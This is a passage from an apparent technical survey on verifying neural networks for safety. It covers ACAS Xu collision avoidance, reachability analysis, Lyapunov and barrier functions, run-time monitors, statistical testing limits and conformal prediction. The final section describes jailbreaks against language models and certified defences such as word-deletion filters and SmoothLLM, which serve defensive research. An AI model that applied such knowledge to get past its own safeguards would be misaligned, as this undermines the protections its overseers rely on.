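Defenders of these methods can reply that the network was never supposed to find trucks. Hsieh and colleagues argue that although a lane is hard to define in pixels, the safety requirement for keeping to it is fairly obvious. The controller needs two numbers, and engineers can measure both independently. The condition "the estimated distance from the lane centre is within 0.3 metres of the true distance" (an invented limit) is exact and doesn't mention pixels. This partial specification omits most of what a person would see in the picture, but it may include everything the steering task requires.

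This is a good reply for taxiing and landing, where the controller mostly needs the aircraft's position from the camera. However, the bound has to cover the whole chain of software. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) attaches statistical margins to the detected outline of the runway, and points out that an error in finding the runway carries over into the estimate of the aircraft's position. Air traffic controllers or a separate sensor must also ensure that the runway is clear. That assumption belongs to the fifth premise and needs its own evidence.

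For a pedestrian detector, the reply seems to fail because the unexpected object is what the system has to find. A partial specification can still help. A car that must stop for anything solid in its lane doesn't need to distinguish a child from a deer, so the engineer can require an accurate distance to the nearest solid object of any kind. This requirement defines the right answer for a scene without defining "pedestrian", which removes much of the difficulty with the fourth premise.

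The third premise is still a problem, because the set of images would have to cover every solid object, including ones nobody has photographed. The braking benchmark already requires a distance instead of a label, but its proofs cover only the obstacle and conditions that its image generators can produce.

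## Control: from a network's output to a safe path

The fifth premise is that correct outputs, together with true assumptions about the rest of the system, keep the system out of the hazard. For a network that steers a vehicle, this must hold over a whole path, because each output moves the vehicle and so changes the next input. A series of outputs that each seem reasonable can still end in a crash.

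Researchers have studied this problem most closely in ACAS Xu, the collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its designers first stored the advice for every kind of encounter in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about the memory available in certified aircraft hardware. *Reluplex* (2017) describes the proposed replacement, 45 small neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes.

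Seven variables describe an encounter between the drone and another aircraft, the intruder. Two of them, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height, determine which of the 45 networks to use. The other five are that network's inputs: the distance between the aircraft, the direction of the intruder, its heading and the two speeds. Each network has 300 ReLUs and scores "clear of conflict", weak turns of 1.5 degrees per second and strong turns of 3 degrees per second. The system advises the option with the lowest score.

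### Open-loop and closed-loop properties

An open-loop property concerns a single run of the network, while a closed-loop property concerns how the network, sensors and aircraft behave together over time. "The drone never collides with the intruder" is a closed-loop property, but the standard ACAS Xu benchmark contains only open-loop ones.

The best known is φ3, the head-on case quoted earlier. *Reluplex* defines it for these inputs:

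- The aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart.
- The intruder is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its heading differs from the drone's by at least 3.10 radians, so it is flying almost exactly the opposite way.
- The drone flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

For every such input, "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score, so the output must be one of the four turns. *Reluplex* reports proofs for all 42 networks to which φ3 applies, and they took almost eight hours in total. Such proofs have since become routine. Ladner and colleagues report that three verifiers decided all 186 ACAS Xu problems in 2026, with a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

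Yet satisfying φ3 does not help prevent a collision. The aircraft approach each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn moves the drone only about 22 feet sideways in that time. ACAS Xu is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which aircraft at the same height come within 500 feet. If the aircraft in φ3 are at the same height, a near collision happens whatever the network outputs.

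To avoid the intruder, the drone has to turn much earlier, in a suitable direction, and for long enough, which no property of a single output can guarantee.

Violating an open-loop property may also be harmless. Another property, φ2, requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower than the drone. *Reluplex* found counterexamples for 35 of the 36 networks it tested. People later judged this behaviour acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

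*Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) pointed out that nobody had proved that the aircraft would avoid a collision from every starting position.

### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to find such a proof. They first needed a plant model, the equations assumed for the physical system that the controller steers. Theirs makes several assumptions that favour ACAS Xu:

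- The sensors make no errors.
- The drone flies at constant speed and follows each piece of advice immediately and exactly.
- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.

A proof that assumes intruders never turn and aircraft respond instantly would cover only ideal encounters, because real intruders turn and real aircraft take time to respond. A collision under the same assumptions would be more informative, because a system that must handle difficult encounters should at least handle easy ones.

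Bak and Tran used reachability analysis, which calculates the set of all states that a system can get into. Most such analyses work forwards from the starting states. Here those include every heading and speed at any distance beyond 60,760 feet (about 18.5 kilometres), where the networks start to give advice. Earlier studies of these networks had covered only small parts of this set. Bak and Tran worked backwards from the near collisions instead:

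1. They changed the system so that it rounds positions, speeds and headings to a grid before computing the network's inputs. All the states in one cell of the grid then lead to the same advice, and the computer can simply run the network once for each cell.
2. They divided the near collisions into cells, also distinguishing them by the previous advice and by whether the aircraft had been flying level. Their first, coarse grid gave 1,267,200 cells.
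3. For each cell, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
4. They ran the network on those earlier states and discarded the ones where its advice would have sent the drone somewhere else.
5. They repeated steps 3 and 4 with the states that remained. If none remained, no path led to that near collision. If one remained in which the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, they had found a complete path from a permitted start to a near collision.
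6. They replayed the path without rounding. If the aircraft now stayed apart, they refined the grid and searched again.

They prove that this procedure eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a near collision in the original one. It usually found a near collision in less than a minute.

In one case, an intruder flying at 1,113 feet per second approached a drone flying at 140. The network output a right turn as soon as the intruder came within range, but 58 seconds into the simulation the aircraft were 309 feet apart. In a more worrying case, the drone had already crossed the intruder's path and was moving away from it. The network then output a series of right turns that took the drone back into the path, and the two came within 254 feet of each other. If the drone had kept flying straight, they would have passed more than 4,000 feet apart.

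In a third case, the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision. At that moment the intruder was passing directly behind the drone, so the angle that gives its direction jumped from −180 to 180 degrees. Both numbers stand for the same direction, but they are very different inputs to a neural network. Bak and Tran think this jump is a likely cause.

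These results apply to networks based on an early prototype, so they don't show that later versions of ACAS Xu have the same faults. The first two cases also involve extreme speeds, with a drone at about the speed of a car on a motorway and an intruder close to the speed of sound. But the designers intended the networks to handle drone speeds from 100 to 1,200 feet per second and intruder speeds up to 1,200, and all these cases fall within those ranges.

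### What Bak and Tran could prove

Most of the near collisions involved a slow drone and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran tried again with drone speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. This time the proof succeeded. It required 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes on a large server.

The proof covers only the system with rounded inputs. Engineers could install the rounding along with the networks so that the proof applies to the system that flies, though this would probably make the advice slightly worse. The proof would also avoid most of the floating-point problems described earlier, because the method runs the network instead of analyzing its layers.

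A more serious limitation is that the analysis checks for near collisions only once a second. If two aircraft fly head-on at 1,000 feet per second each, the distance between them shrinks by 2,000 feet between checks. The danger zone is only 1,000 feet across, so they could pass through it without the analysis registering a near collision. Bak and Tran say known methods could extend the proof to the time between checks, but they didn't do this.

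The limit on speed matters too. In the range just below it, between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, the original system had a near collision when the drone flew at 964.

An earlier paper, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019), proved closed-loop safety for two simplified systems inspired by the ACAS X family. Its method can allow for sensor errors, inexact turns and slow pilots, which Bak and Tran's analysis ignores. However, the horizontal system had smaller networks, and its proof took 227 hours of processor time even though it covered only one speed for each aircraft (200 and 185 feet per second). For the same two speeds, Bak and Tran proved the rounded version of the larger ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute.

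They also compared their search with random simulation. They ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, drawn evenly from the whole range of starting conditions. In level flight, each batch produced 17 near collisions on average, or about one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft were also approaching each other vertically, only about one batch in 14 produced any.

The simulations also understated the range of speeds at which the danger arises. In 150 million level encounters, the fastest drone involved in a near collision was flying at 452 feet per second, but the backward search found a case at 882. An engineer who relied on the simulations might have concluded that drones faster than about 500 feet per second were safe.

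Designers of collision-avoidance systems usually ask instead how the number of near collisions with the system compares with the number without it. Bak and Tran warn that a system can do well on this measure and still cause collisions that would not otherwise have happened. People may reasonably accept a system that prevents far more collisions than it causes, but they can't claim that it never steers an aircraft into danger.

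### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Tracing paths can require checking millions of cases, so control engineers often look for a single function of the state that makes tracing unnecessary.

A Lyapunov function V works like height in a bowl. Suppose that a control u takes the system from state x to state f(x, u), and that the target is the state 0. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, give three conditions:

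- V(0) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 for every other state x.
- For every other state x, some control u makes V(f(x, u)) smaller than V(x).

If the controller always chooses such a u, V keeps falling and the state approaches the target. For example, suppose x is a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, and the controller halves x every second. Then V(x) = x² satisfies the conditions, because it falls to a quarter of its value each second.

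In practice, a verifier can check the third condition only within some region X. The state might leave X while V is still falling, and the proof doesn't cover what happens outside. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore calculate c, the lowest value of V among the points outside X that the system could reach from X in one step. A path that starts in X with V below c can never leave, because V would have to rise to c or more. They also exclude a small area around the target, where V falls too slowly for a reliable numerical check. The proof may then show that the system ends up close to the target, but not that it gets there.

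A barrier function B deals with safety directly. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, require that every state with B(x) ≥ 0 is safe, and that in each of these states some permitted control satisfies

(rate of change of B) + αB ≥ 0,

where α is a positive number. B may fall, but it has to fall more and more slowly as it approaches zero, so it never becomes negative.

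A car is d metres from a stationary obstacle and moving towards it at v metres per second. Its brakes reduce its speed by 7 metres per second every second, so it needs v²/14 metres to stop. The distance left over after stopping is B = d − v²/14. Whenever B is zero or more, d is also zero or more, so the car has not hit the obstacle.

Under full braking, d changes at the rate −v. The braking distance v²/14 changes at the rate 2v × (−7) / 14, which is also −v. The two changes cancel, so B stays constant and the condition holds. The car can therefore avoid the obstacle by braking fully as long as B is zero or more.

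For more complex systems, researchers train a neural network to serve as V or B and then verify the conditions over the whole region. This is harder than verifying an open-loop property, because the conditions involve the plant model as well as the network. The conditions for a barrier function also involve the slope of the network's output, so Vertovec and colleagues extended linear relaxation to bound slopes.

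### How large the verified systems are

Vertovec and colleagues verified barrier functions with up to three hidden layers, of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. The largest took 145 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, while an older solver, dReal, ran out of time. On a smaller network that both could handle, their method took 1.7 seconds and dReal took 635. Their slowest case had only two layers of 64 neurons, yet it took 36 minutes and required about 3 million regions, so network size isn't the only source of difficulty.

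The 2026 competition included 12 networks that combine a safety certificate with a controller and a plant model. The systems have two to six state variables (the numbers that describe a system at a given moment), and the combined networks have at most about 4,000 parameters. Three verifiers decided all 12, proving six and refuting six.

Another benchmark tests whether a Lyapunov function decreases along the paths of a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. The quadrotor has six state variables, and Ladner and colleagues list the benchmark's network as having only 275 parameters. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck decided all 80 problems, but no other verifier proved any of them. α,β-CROWN's developers told Kaulen and colleagues that their 2025 method can more than halve the running time on problems with Lyapunov functions.

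Recent papers on individual systems work at a similar scale. Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested their method on an inverted pendulum and a path-following vehicle. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) certifies a controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height. This system has three state variables. The paper uses a separate linear analysis to cover the area close to the target, and so avoids the gap that Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave.

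These are small systems. Describing just the position, orientation and motion of a rigid aircraft takes 12 variables. If a verifier divides each variable's range into ten parts, six variables give a million cells and 12 give a trillion. Good verifiers divide the space more efficiently, but the computation required still grows rapidly with the number of variables. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) reports this limitation even for its fast new method, which it tests on six systems.

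### Run-time monitors and backup controllers

Engineers can often avoid verifying a complicated network by adding a simple backup controller that they can verify. While the vehicle is in use, a program called a run-time monitor repeatedly checks whether the vehicle is about to leave the region where the backup is proved safe. If so, the backup takes over.

In the braking example, the backup is full braking and the proved region is B ≥ 0. The monitor has to act before B reaches zero, because the network stays in control until the next check. Suppose the monitor checks ten times a second and the car can accelerate by at most 3 metres per second every second. A car travelling at 14 metres per second could reach 14.3 by the next check, after covering about 1.4 metres. It would then need another 14.6 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore start the brakes if the obstacle is less than about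 16 metres away.

With this arrangement, engineers can make the network as large as they like without proving anything about it. They have to verify only the monitor and the backup, which may be a few lines of arithmetic. Vertovec and colleagues mention a related use of barrier functions in safety filters, which adjust an unsafe command instead of handing control to a backup.

The monitor needs accurate values for d and v. If they come from a camera, we again face the full problem of stating what an image means. The monitor also needs a suitable backup. A car can stop, but most aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so a drone needs a manoeuvre that keeps it clear of other traffic until the encounter is over. Even for a car, full braking only protects against hitting the obstacle in front, since another car may be following closely behind.

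Using Bak and Tran's proof would also require a monitor, because the proof applies only while the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. At lower speeds, something other than the networks would have to keep the drone out of danger.

### When the plant model is wrong

An error in the plant model can invalidate a closed-loop guarantee, but not an open-loop property such as φ3, which doesn't involve the aircraft's motion.

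On the icy road described earlier, the brakes are only a fifth as effective. The monitor applies them 16 metres from the obstacle, as designed, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 12 metres per second. Under full braking on ice, B falls at the rate 0.8v instead of staying constant, so the proof that B never becomes negative doesn't apply.

Bak and Tran's proof likewise gives no assurance if the intruder turns or the drone responds late. The quadrotor benchmark has a further weakness because its plant model is itself a neural network trained to imitate the equations of flight. A proof can be exact for this model and still be wrong about the quadrotor.

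Small errors in the model are often harmless. In the lane example, V still falls if the controller reduces the distance from the centre by a tenth each second instead of a half. But engineers need to know how much error a proof can tolerate. They can find out by adding a disturbance term to the plant model and requiring the conditions to hold for every disturbance up to a stated size.

If the wind can push the car in the lane example sideways by up to 0.25 metres each second, the car's distance from the centre after each second is at most 0.25 metres more than half the previous distance. The distance therefore shrinks whenever the car is more than 0.5 metres from the centre. This gives a weaker but more realistic guarantee that the distance will eventually fall below any value above 0.5 metres, and that once the car is within 0.5 metres of the centre, it will stay there.

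The crosswind proof by Daggitt and colleagues uses limits of this kind for both wind and sensor error. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* lets the limit vary with the state, so the model can allow for larger disturbances in some states than in others.

An engineer could assume only that the brakes reduce the car's speed by at least 5 metres per second every second. The barrier function becomes B = d − v²/10, which never decreases during full braking as long as the assumption is true. At 14 metres per second, the car must allow 19.6 metres for braking instead of 14. Allowing for ice as well would require the 70 metres calculated earlier, and a car that kept that distance on a dry city street would be almost useless.

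The fifth premise now requires only that the disturbances stay within their limits, not that the plant model be exact. Engineers can test this by measuring how quickly cars stop on different roads. A monitor can also compare the car's actual deceleration with the expected value and lower the speed limit when they differ. On ice, though, the monitor may not detect a difference until the car is already braking for an obstacle. Gusts of wind are harder to handle because, like the radar errors discussed earlier, they may have no upper limit that is both credible and small enough for a useful proof.

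## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

When engineers can't prove that a failure never happens, they can try to bound how often it happens. The third premise then becomes that inputs in use occur with the probabilities the guarantee assumes, rather than that they lie in a set X. This is harder to check, because a single unexpected input seldom shows that an assumed probability is wrong.

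### Three sources of chance

Suppose an engineer reports, with 95% confidence, that a detector misses at most 0.3% of pedestrians. The 0.3% bounds a probability over inputs, which depends on which pedestrians the car meets and how often. The 95% refers to the sample of test images. A sample may happen to contain few difficult images and so give a bound that is too low, but with the engineer's method this happens for at most 5% of samples.

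The system itself can also be random. Language models usually pick each word at random from a list of likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different answers. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) distinguish the chance of a harmful answer to one fixed prompt from the estimates that other researchers get by sampling many prompts.

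A method can involve two of these probabilities. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (2025) estimates the range of a network's internal values by running it on inputs sampled from a region. The method needs ln(1 − ψ) / ln(R) samples to give confidence ψ that the estimated range is correct for at least a fraction R of the region. About 3,000 samples give 95% confidence for 99.9% of the region. The other 0.1% may contain a counterexample, so the estimate doesn't establish the first premise.

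Other verifiers directly calculate a probability over inputs. Near the input (1.0, 0.2), the small pedestrian network from earlier computes y = x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.1, which is 0.5 at that input. Suppose sensor noise adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 0.1 to each input. Then y has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √10 ≈ 0.32, and the probability that y is negative, meaning "no pedestrian", is about 5.7%.

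Linear relaxation bounds the outputs of larger networks with straight lines, which are linear in the noise even though the outputs are not. *Where Does a Logistic Risk Model Fail?* (2026) uses this to calculate how often such a bound can fail, without estimating from samples. *BaB-prob* (2025) adds branch and bound to decide whether a prediction survives the noise with at least a required probability, such as 95%. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026), Li, Chen and colleagues instead look for parts of the input space that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe, which gives a guaranteed range for the probability of a safe output.

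All three methods take the distribution of the inputs as given. An engineer who assumed a standard deviation of 0.05 in the example, instead of the true 0.1, would calculate a failure probability of 0.08%, about 70 times too low.

### What failure-free tests can show

If engineers don't know the distribution but can sample from it, they can run the system and count failures. The Clopper–Pearson interval is a standard way to turn that count into a bound. If x failures occur in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound is the failure probability at which x or fewer failures would occur only 5% of the time. The lower bound is calculated the same way, but with x or more failures.

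With no failures, the upper bound solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05,

so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure therefore give a bound of 0.3%. A single failure among them would raise it to about 0.47%. (Nazeri and colleagues use a two-sided version, which divides the 5% between the two bounds and gives about 3.7/n when there are no failures.) Higher confidence costs relatively little: at 99.9% the rule becomes 6.9/n.

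Showing that a system has a lower failure rate takes many more trials. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss the requirement that civil airliners have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Even at that rate, they write, the chance of at least one such failure is about 0.1 in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. But if each hour counts as a trial, the 3/n rule requires three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously, or 340 years for a thousand.

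Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, which is ten times stricter than 10⁻⁹ per hour. The first failure is then expected after about 10¹⁰ hours of testing, which would take 1,141,550 years with one unit or 114 years with 10,000 units tested at once.

Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with prior beliefs, also requires long testing to support a claim that failures are very rare. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who begins with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees t hours without a failure, should give the system a 50% chance of surviving another t hours. Strong prior beliefs can replace some of the testing, but they need their own evidence. An observer who concludes after a thousand failure-free hours that the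 median time to failure is a million hours must have more or less believed it at the start.

Engineers can test a neural network on recorded images much faster than by driving a car, but still not fast enough to verify very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with ten inputs a second may fail on only 2.8 inputs in 10¹⁵ to meet their target. By the 3/n rule, the test needs about 10¹⁵ images without an error. At a million images a second, it would take 34 years, and someone would have to label every image correctly. The images would also have to be independent of each other, and consecutive video frames are not.

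Engineers also cannot simply multiply the failure rates of separate parts. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 30,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian about once in 900 million. But testing whether the misses are independent is as hard as testing the pair. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for every version. Two networks trained on similar photographs probably share difficult inputs too.

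Testing works well for modest reliability targets. About 3,000 representative emergencies without a failure are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that an emergency brake fails less than once in 1,000 uses. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate very high reliability.

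### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method for putting a margin of error around the output of any model, however large or inaccurate the model is. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe it in four steps. Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle, and an engineer wants a range that contains the true distance 90% of the time (the figures are invented):

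1. Choose a rough measure of the model's uncertainty. Here it is the size of the network's error.
2. Define a score that is higher when an answer agrees less well with the model. Here the score of a distance is how many metres it lies from the network's estimate.
3. Compute the scores of the right answers for n calibration images that the network did not see in training. Sort them and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted error rate. With 19 images and α = 0.1, this is the 18th smallest score, say 1.2 metres.
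4. For a new image, report every answer whose score is at most that value. Here that means the estimate plus or minus 1.2 metres.

The reported range contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − α and, if no two errors are equal, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The proof requires the calibration images and the new image to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 20 images is equally likely. The error on the new image is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, so it is among the 18 smallest with probability 18/20. The guarantee holds even if the network is inaccurate, but the range will be wide.

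For a classifier, the result is a set of labels, such as "pedestrian or cyclist". Kaulen and colleagues report that the verifier NNV now includes a conformal method for networks and inputs too large for its other methods, though they note that the conformal method gives only probabilistic guarantees.

Independent samples from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but calibration images from the summer are not exchangeable with camera images from December. Exchangeability therefore takes the place of the third premise here.

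Even with exchangeable images, the 90% is an average over both calibration samples and inputs. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) derives how the long-run coverage, the share of ranges that contain the true distance, varies from one calibration sample to another. With 19 calibration images, coverage is below 80% for about 8% of samples. With 999, it is almost always between 87% and 93%.

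The guarantee is an average over all inputs, and adding calibration images doesn't change that. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, give the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The predictions could be right for 95% of all patients and wrong for every patient under 25. Likewise, if 1% of the pedestrians a car meets are children, a 99% guarantee can hold even if the reported distance range is wrong for every child.

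Ideally the guarantee would hold for each input separately. Barber and colleagues explain that, for continuous inputs, a method that makes no assumptions about the distribution can achieve this only if its ranges have infinite expected length. The calibration data almost never contain an input identical to the new one, and the right answers for the new input could be distributed differently.

Barber and colleagues also study a weaker goal, which is coverage of at least 1 − α for every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population. A simple way to achieve this is to reduce the overall error rate to αδ. For 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, overall coverage must then be 99.5%, and for groups of at least 1% it must be 99.95%. The ranges become very wide, but they prove that no method can do substantially better.

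Engineers can get stronger guarantees for groups they name in advance, for example by calibrating separately on images of children. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) extends this idea to whole families of groups. But someone has to think of the group and collect enough examples of it. If the position (n + 1)(1 − α) is larger than n, the range becomes infinite. A 90% guarantee for children therefore needs at least 9 images of children, a 99.9% guarantee needs 999, and an error rate of 10⁻⁹ would require almost a billion.

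### From local certificates to a failure rate

To turn proofs about regions of inputs into a failure rate, an engineer can divide the possible inputs into cells and bound the probability of failure in each one. The operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input in use, supplies a weight for each cell. The engineer then multiplies each bound by its weight and adds up the results. With invented figures:

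| Cell | Weight | Failure bound | Weight × bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.9 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.0000009 |
| Dusk | 0.09 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.000009 |
| Fog | 0.01 | 1 (nothing proved) | 0.01 |

The total is about 0.01, and nearly all of it comes from fog. Even a perfect proof for daylight and dusk would reduce it by only a tenth of a percent.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) developed a method of this kind. They make the cells small enough that all inputs in one cell should have the same correct label. They estimate each cell's weight from how dense the data are there, and its failure probability by running the network on random inputs from the cell. They treat a cell that contains examples with different labels as certain to fail. If a cell contains no examples, they assume that the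 label the network gives most often is correct. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and it would hide a region where the network is consistently wrong.

The first test of the method used points in a square, divided into 62,500 cells. The estimated probability of a wrong label was 0.49%. Giving all cells equal weight lowered the estimate to 0.30%, because the network made most of its mistakes where inputs were common.

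The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to 8 or 16 numbers and evaluated only the cells with the largest weights. They suggest that engineers can treat the remaining cells as certain failures. The estimated failure rates were 3.7% for MNIST and 23.4% for CIFAR-10, while the networks mislabelled 2.4% and 8.5% of the test images.

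Zhao and colleagues trust their estimates more than test error because the estimates cover many more inputs. But the method assumes that the data are a random sample of the inputs the network will meet in use. If they are, test error already estimates the same probability. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, the gap between 8.5% and 23.4% is far too large to be due to chance. The method probably overestimates how often the network will meet noisy images, since it treats all inputs within a small region as equally likely.

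*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) extended the method by evaluating a random sample of regions and calculating an upper confidence bound. Dong and colleagues applied it to a simulated underwater vehicle and to a real wheeled robot that recognises five traffic signs. Training against small perturbations improved the estimated reliability of the underwater vehicle's network. For the robot, the same kind of training cut a standard accuracy score from 0.98 to about 0.81, and Dong and colleagues warn that such a loss can outweigh the gain in robustness. Their confidence bound is not a guarantee, because it treats errors in the weights and in each region's estimate as negligible.

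Verified bounds could replace the sampled estimates for each cell, but the cells' weights would still come from data. Suppose engineers have proved a network correct throughout some region, and the next n independent inputs all fall inside it. By the 3/n rule, the probability of an input outside the region could be as high as 3/n. To show that it is below 10⁻⁹, they would need three billion such inputs, just as in ordinary testing.

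The proof saves some work, because engineers only have to check whether each input lies in the region, without having to work out the right answer. A run-time monitor can make the same check on the road and switch to a backup controller when an input falls outside the region.

This works best for networks with a few physical measurements as inputs. If the region consists of small perturbations of stored photographs, its weight is close to zero, because a new photograph almost never matches a stored one to within 2 steps in every pixel, so the monitor would almost always switch to the backup.

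### When the inputs change

Suppose the car in the table moves to a coast where fog makes up 20% of its driving. If driving conditions within each cell stay the same, the three failure bounds still hold, but the total rises from 0.01 to about 0.2. The engineer can recalculate the total because the weights are separate from the bounds, which isn't possible with a single Clopper–Pearson bound for all conditions together. Littlewood and Strigini warn that engineers can't use a program's test results from one environment to predict its reliability in another.

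If no input becomes more than k times as common after testing, the failure rate can't become more than k times as high. After 1,000 failure-free trials, the bound of 0.3% would rise to 6% if fog became 20 times as common and no other input increased by a larger factor. The bound on the error rate in conformal prediction grows by the same factor. But no finite k is large enough if the system can meet an input in use that could never have occurred during testing.

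Weighted conformal prediction makes better use of what engineers know about the change. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) includes it among methods for covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its right answer stays the same. If foggy images have become 20 times as common relative to clear ones, each foggy calibration image counts 20 times as much as each clear one. The exact guarantee requires engineers to know this ratio for every input, but in practice they usually have to estimate it. No weighting can help if the calibration data contain no fog.

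Online conformal methods adjust the range after every prediction, so they don't require knowledge of how the inputs change. With a target error rate of 10%, the car could widen its range by 0.9 metres after each miss and narrow it by 0.1 metres after each success, so that one miss balances nine successes. As long as the network's errors are bounded, the share of misses must approach 10% over time for any sequence of inputs.

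This guarantee assumes that the car learns the true distance after each prediction, and it applies only to the average miss rate over the long run. On the first foggy morning, the predicted range could miss the true distance several times in a row before it becomes wide enough, and one of those misses could cause a collision.

Dong and colleagues suggest estimating the operational profile while the system runs and using a program to detect sudden changes. This method also can only react after the unfamiliar inputs have started to arrive.

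### When an attacker chooses the inputs

A low failure rate over random inputs gives little protection against an attacker, who needs to find only one failure and can then repeat it. In the table, an attacker who can choose the conditions will choose fog. Even in the daylight cell, a failure bound of 10⁻⁶ allows some images to fail. Only a proof that covers every input in a cell rules out failures that an attacker could find there.

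Guarantees give more protection when the system itself generates the randomness. Randomized smoothing draws its noise after the image arrives, so the probability of a false certificate is at most one in a thousand for any image an attacker picks, provided the attacker can't predict the noise. But if the attacker can make 1,000 attempts, the probability of at least one false certificate could be as high as 63%.

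## What has been guaranteed about language models

Attackers matter more for a chatbot than for a camera on a car, because any user can choose the chatbot's input text, called the prompt. A language model is a neural network that takes a text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

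The largest network in the verification competition had 138 million parameters, whereas widely used language models have billions. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) argues that verifiers which analyse a network's layers can't handle models this large and lose too much precision. Most guarantees about language models therefore come from running the model many times or from adding software around it.

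### Why small changes are a poor measure for text

Researchers usually measure the distance between two texts by counting changed words, tokens or characters. But "the patient is now breathing" and "the patient is not breathing" differ by one letter, while "call an ambulance" and "get emergency help at once" ask for the same thing but share no words. A bound that covers a few changed words therefore includes some reversals of meaning and leaves out most ways of rephrasing a request.

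Answers raise the same difficulty, because not every change to an answer matters for safety. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) gives the example of laboratory instructions, where the difference between 2.3 and 2.2 grams is worth certifying. But changing an answer's first word from "You" to "To" may have nothing to do with harm. Harm also depends on context. "Delete everything in that folder" is good advice if the folder holds temporary files, but it is dangerous if the folder holds a hospital's only copy of its records.

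Early certificates for text covered small changes. Some covered replacing words with others from a fixed list, which Chaudhary and colleagues call a toy specification. Others concerned filters that reject harmful prompts. Suppose a filter runs a classifier on a prompt and on every version with up to 20 words deleted, and rejects the prompt if the classifier flags any of them. If the classifier flags a harmful prompt, nobody can get that prompt past the filter by adding up to 20 words. The guarantee therefore depends on an ordinary classifier flagging the original prompt.

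SmoothLLM, a later method, randomly changes characters in a prompt and combines the model's answers to the altered versions. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), it gave the first formal certificate against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. The certificate assumes that an attack always fails once k or more characters change. The paper found that attacks' success rate declines gradually, so it assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε once k or more characters change.

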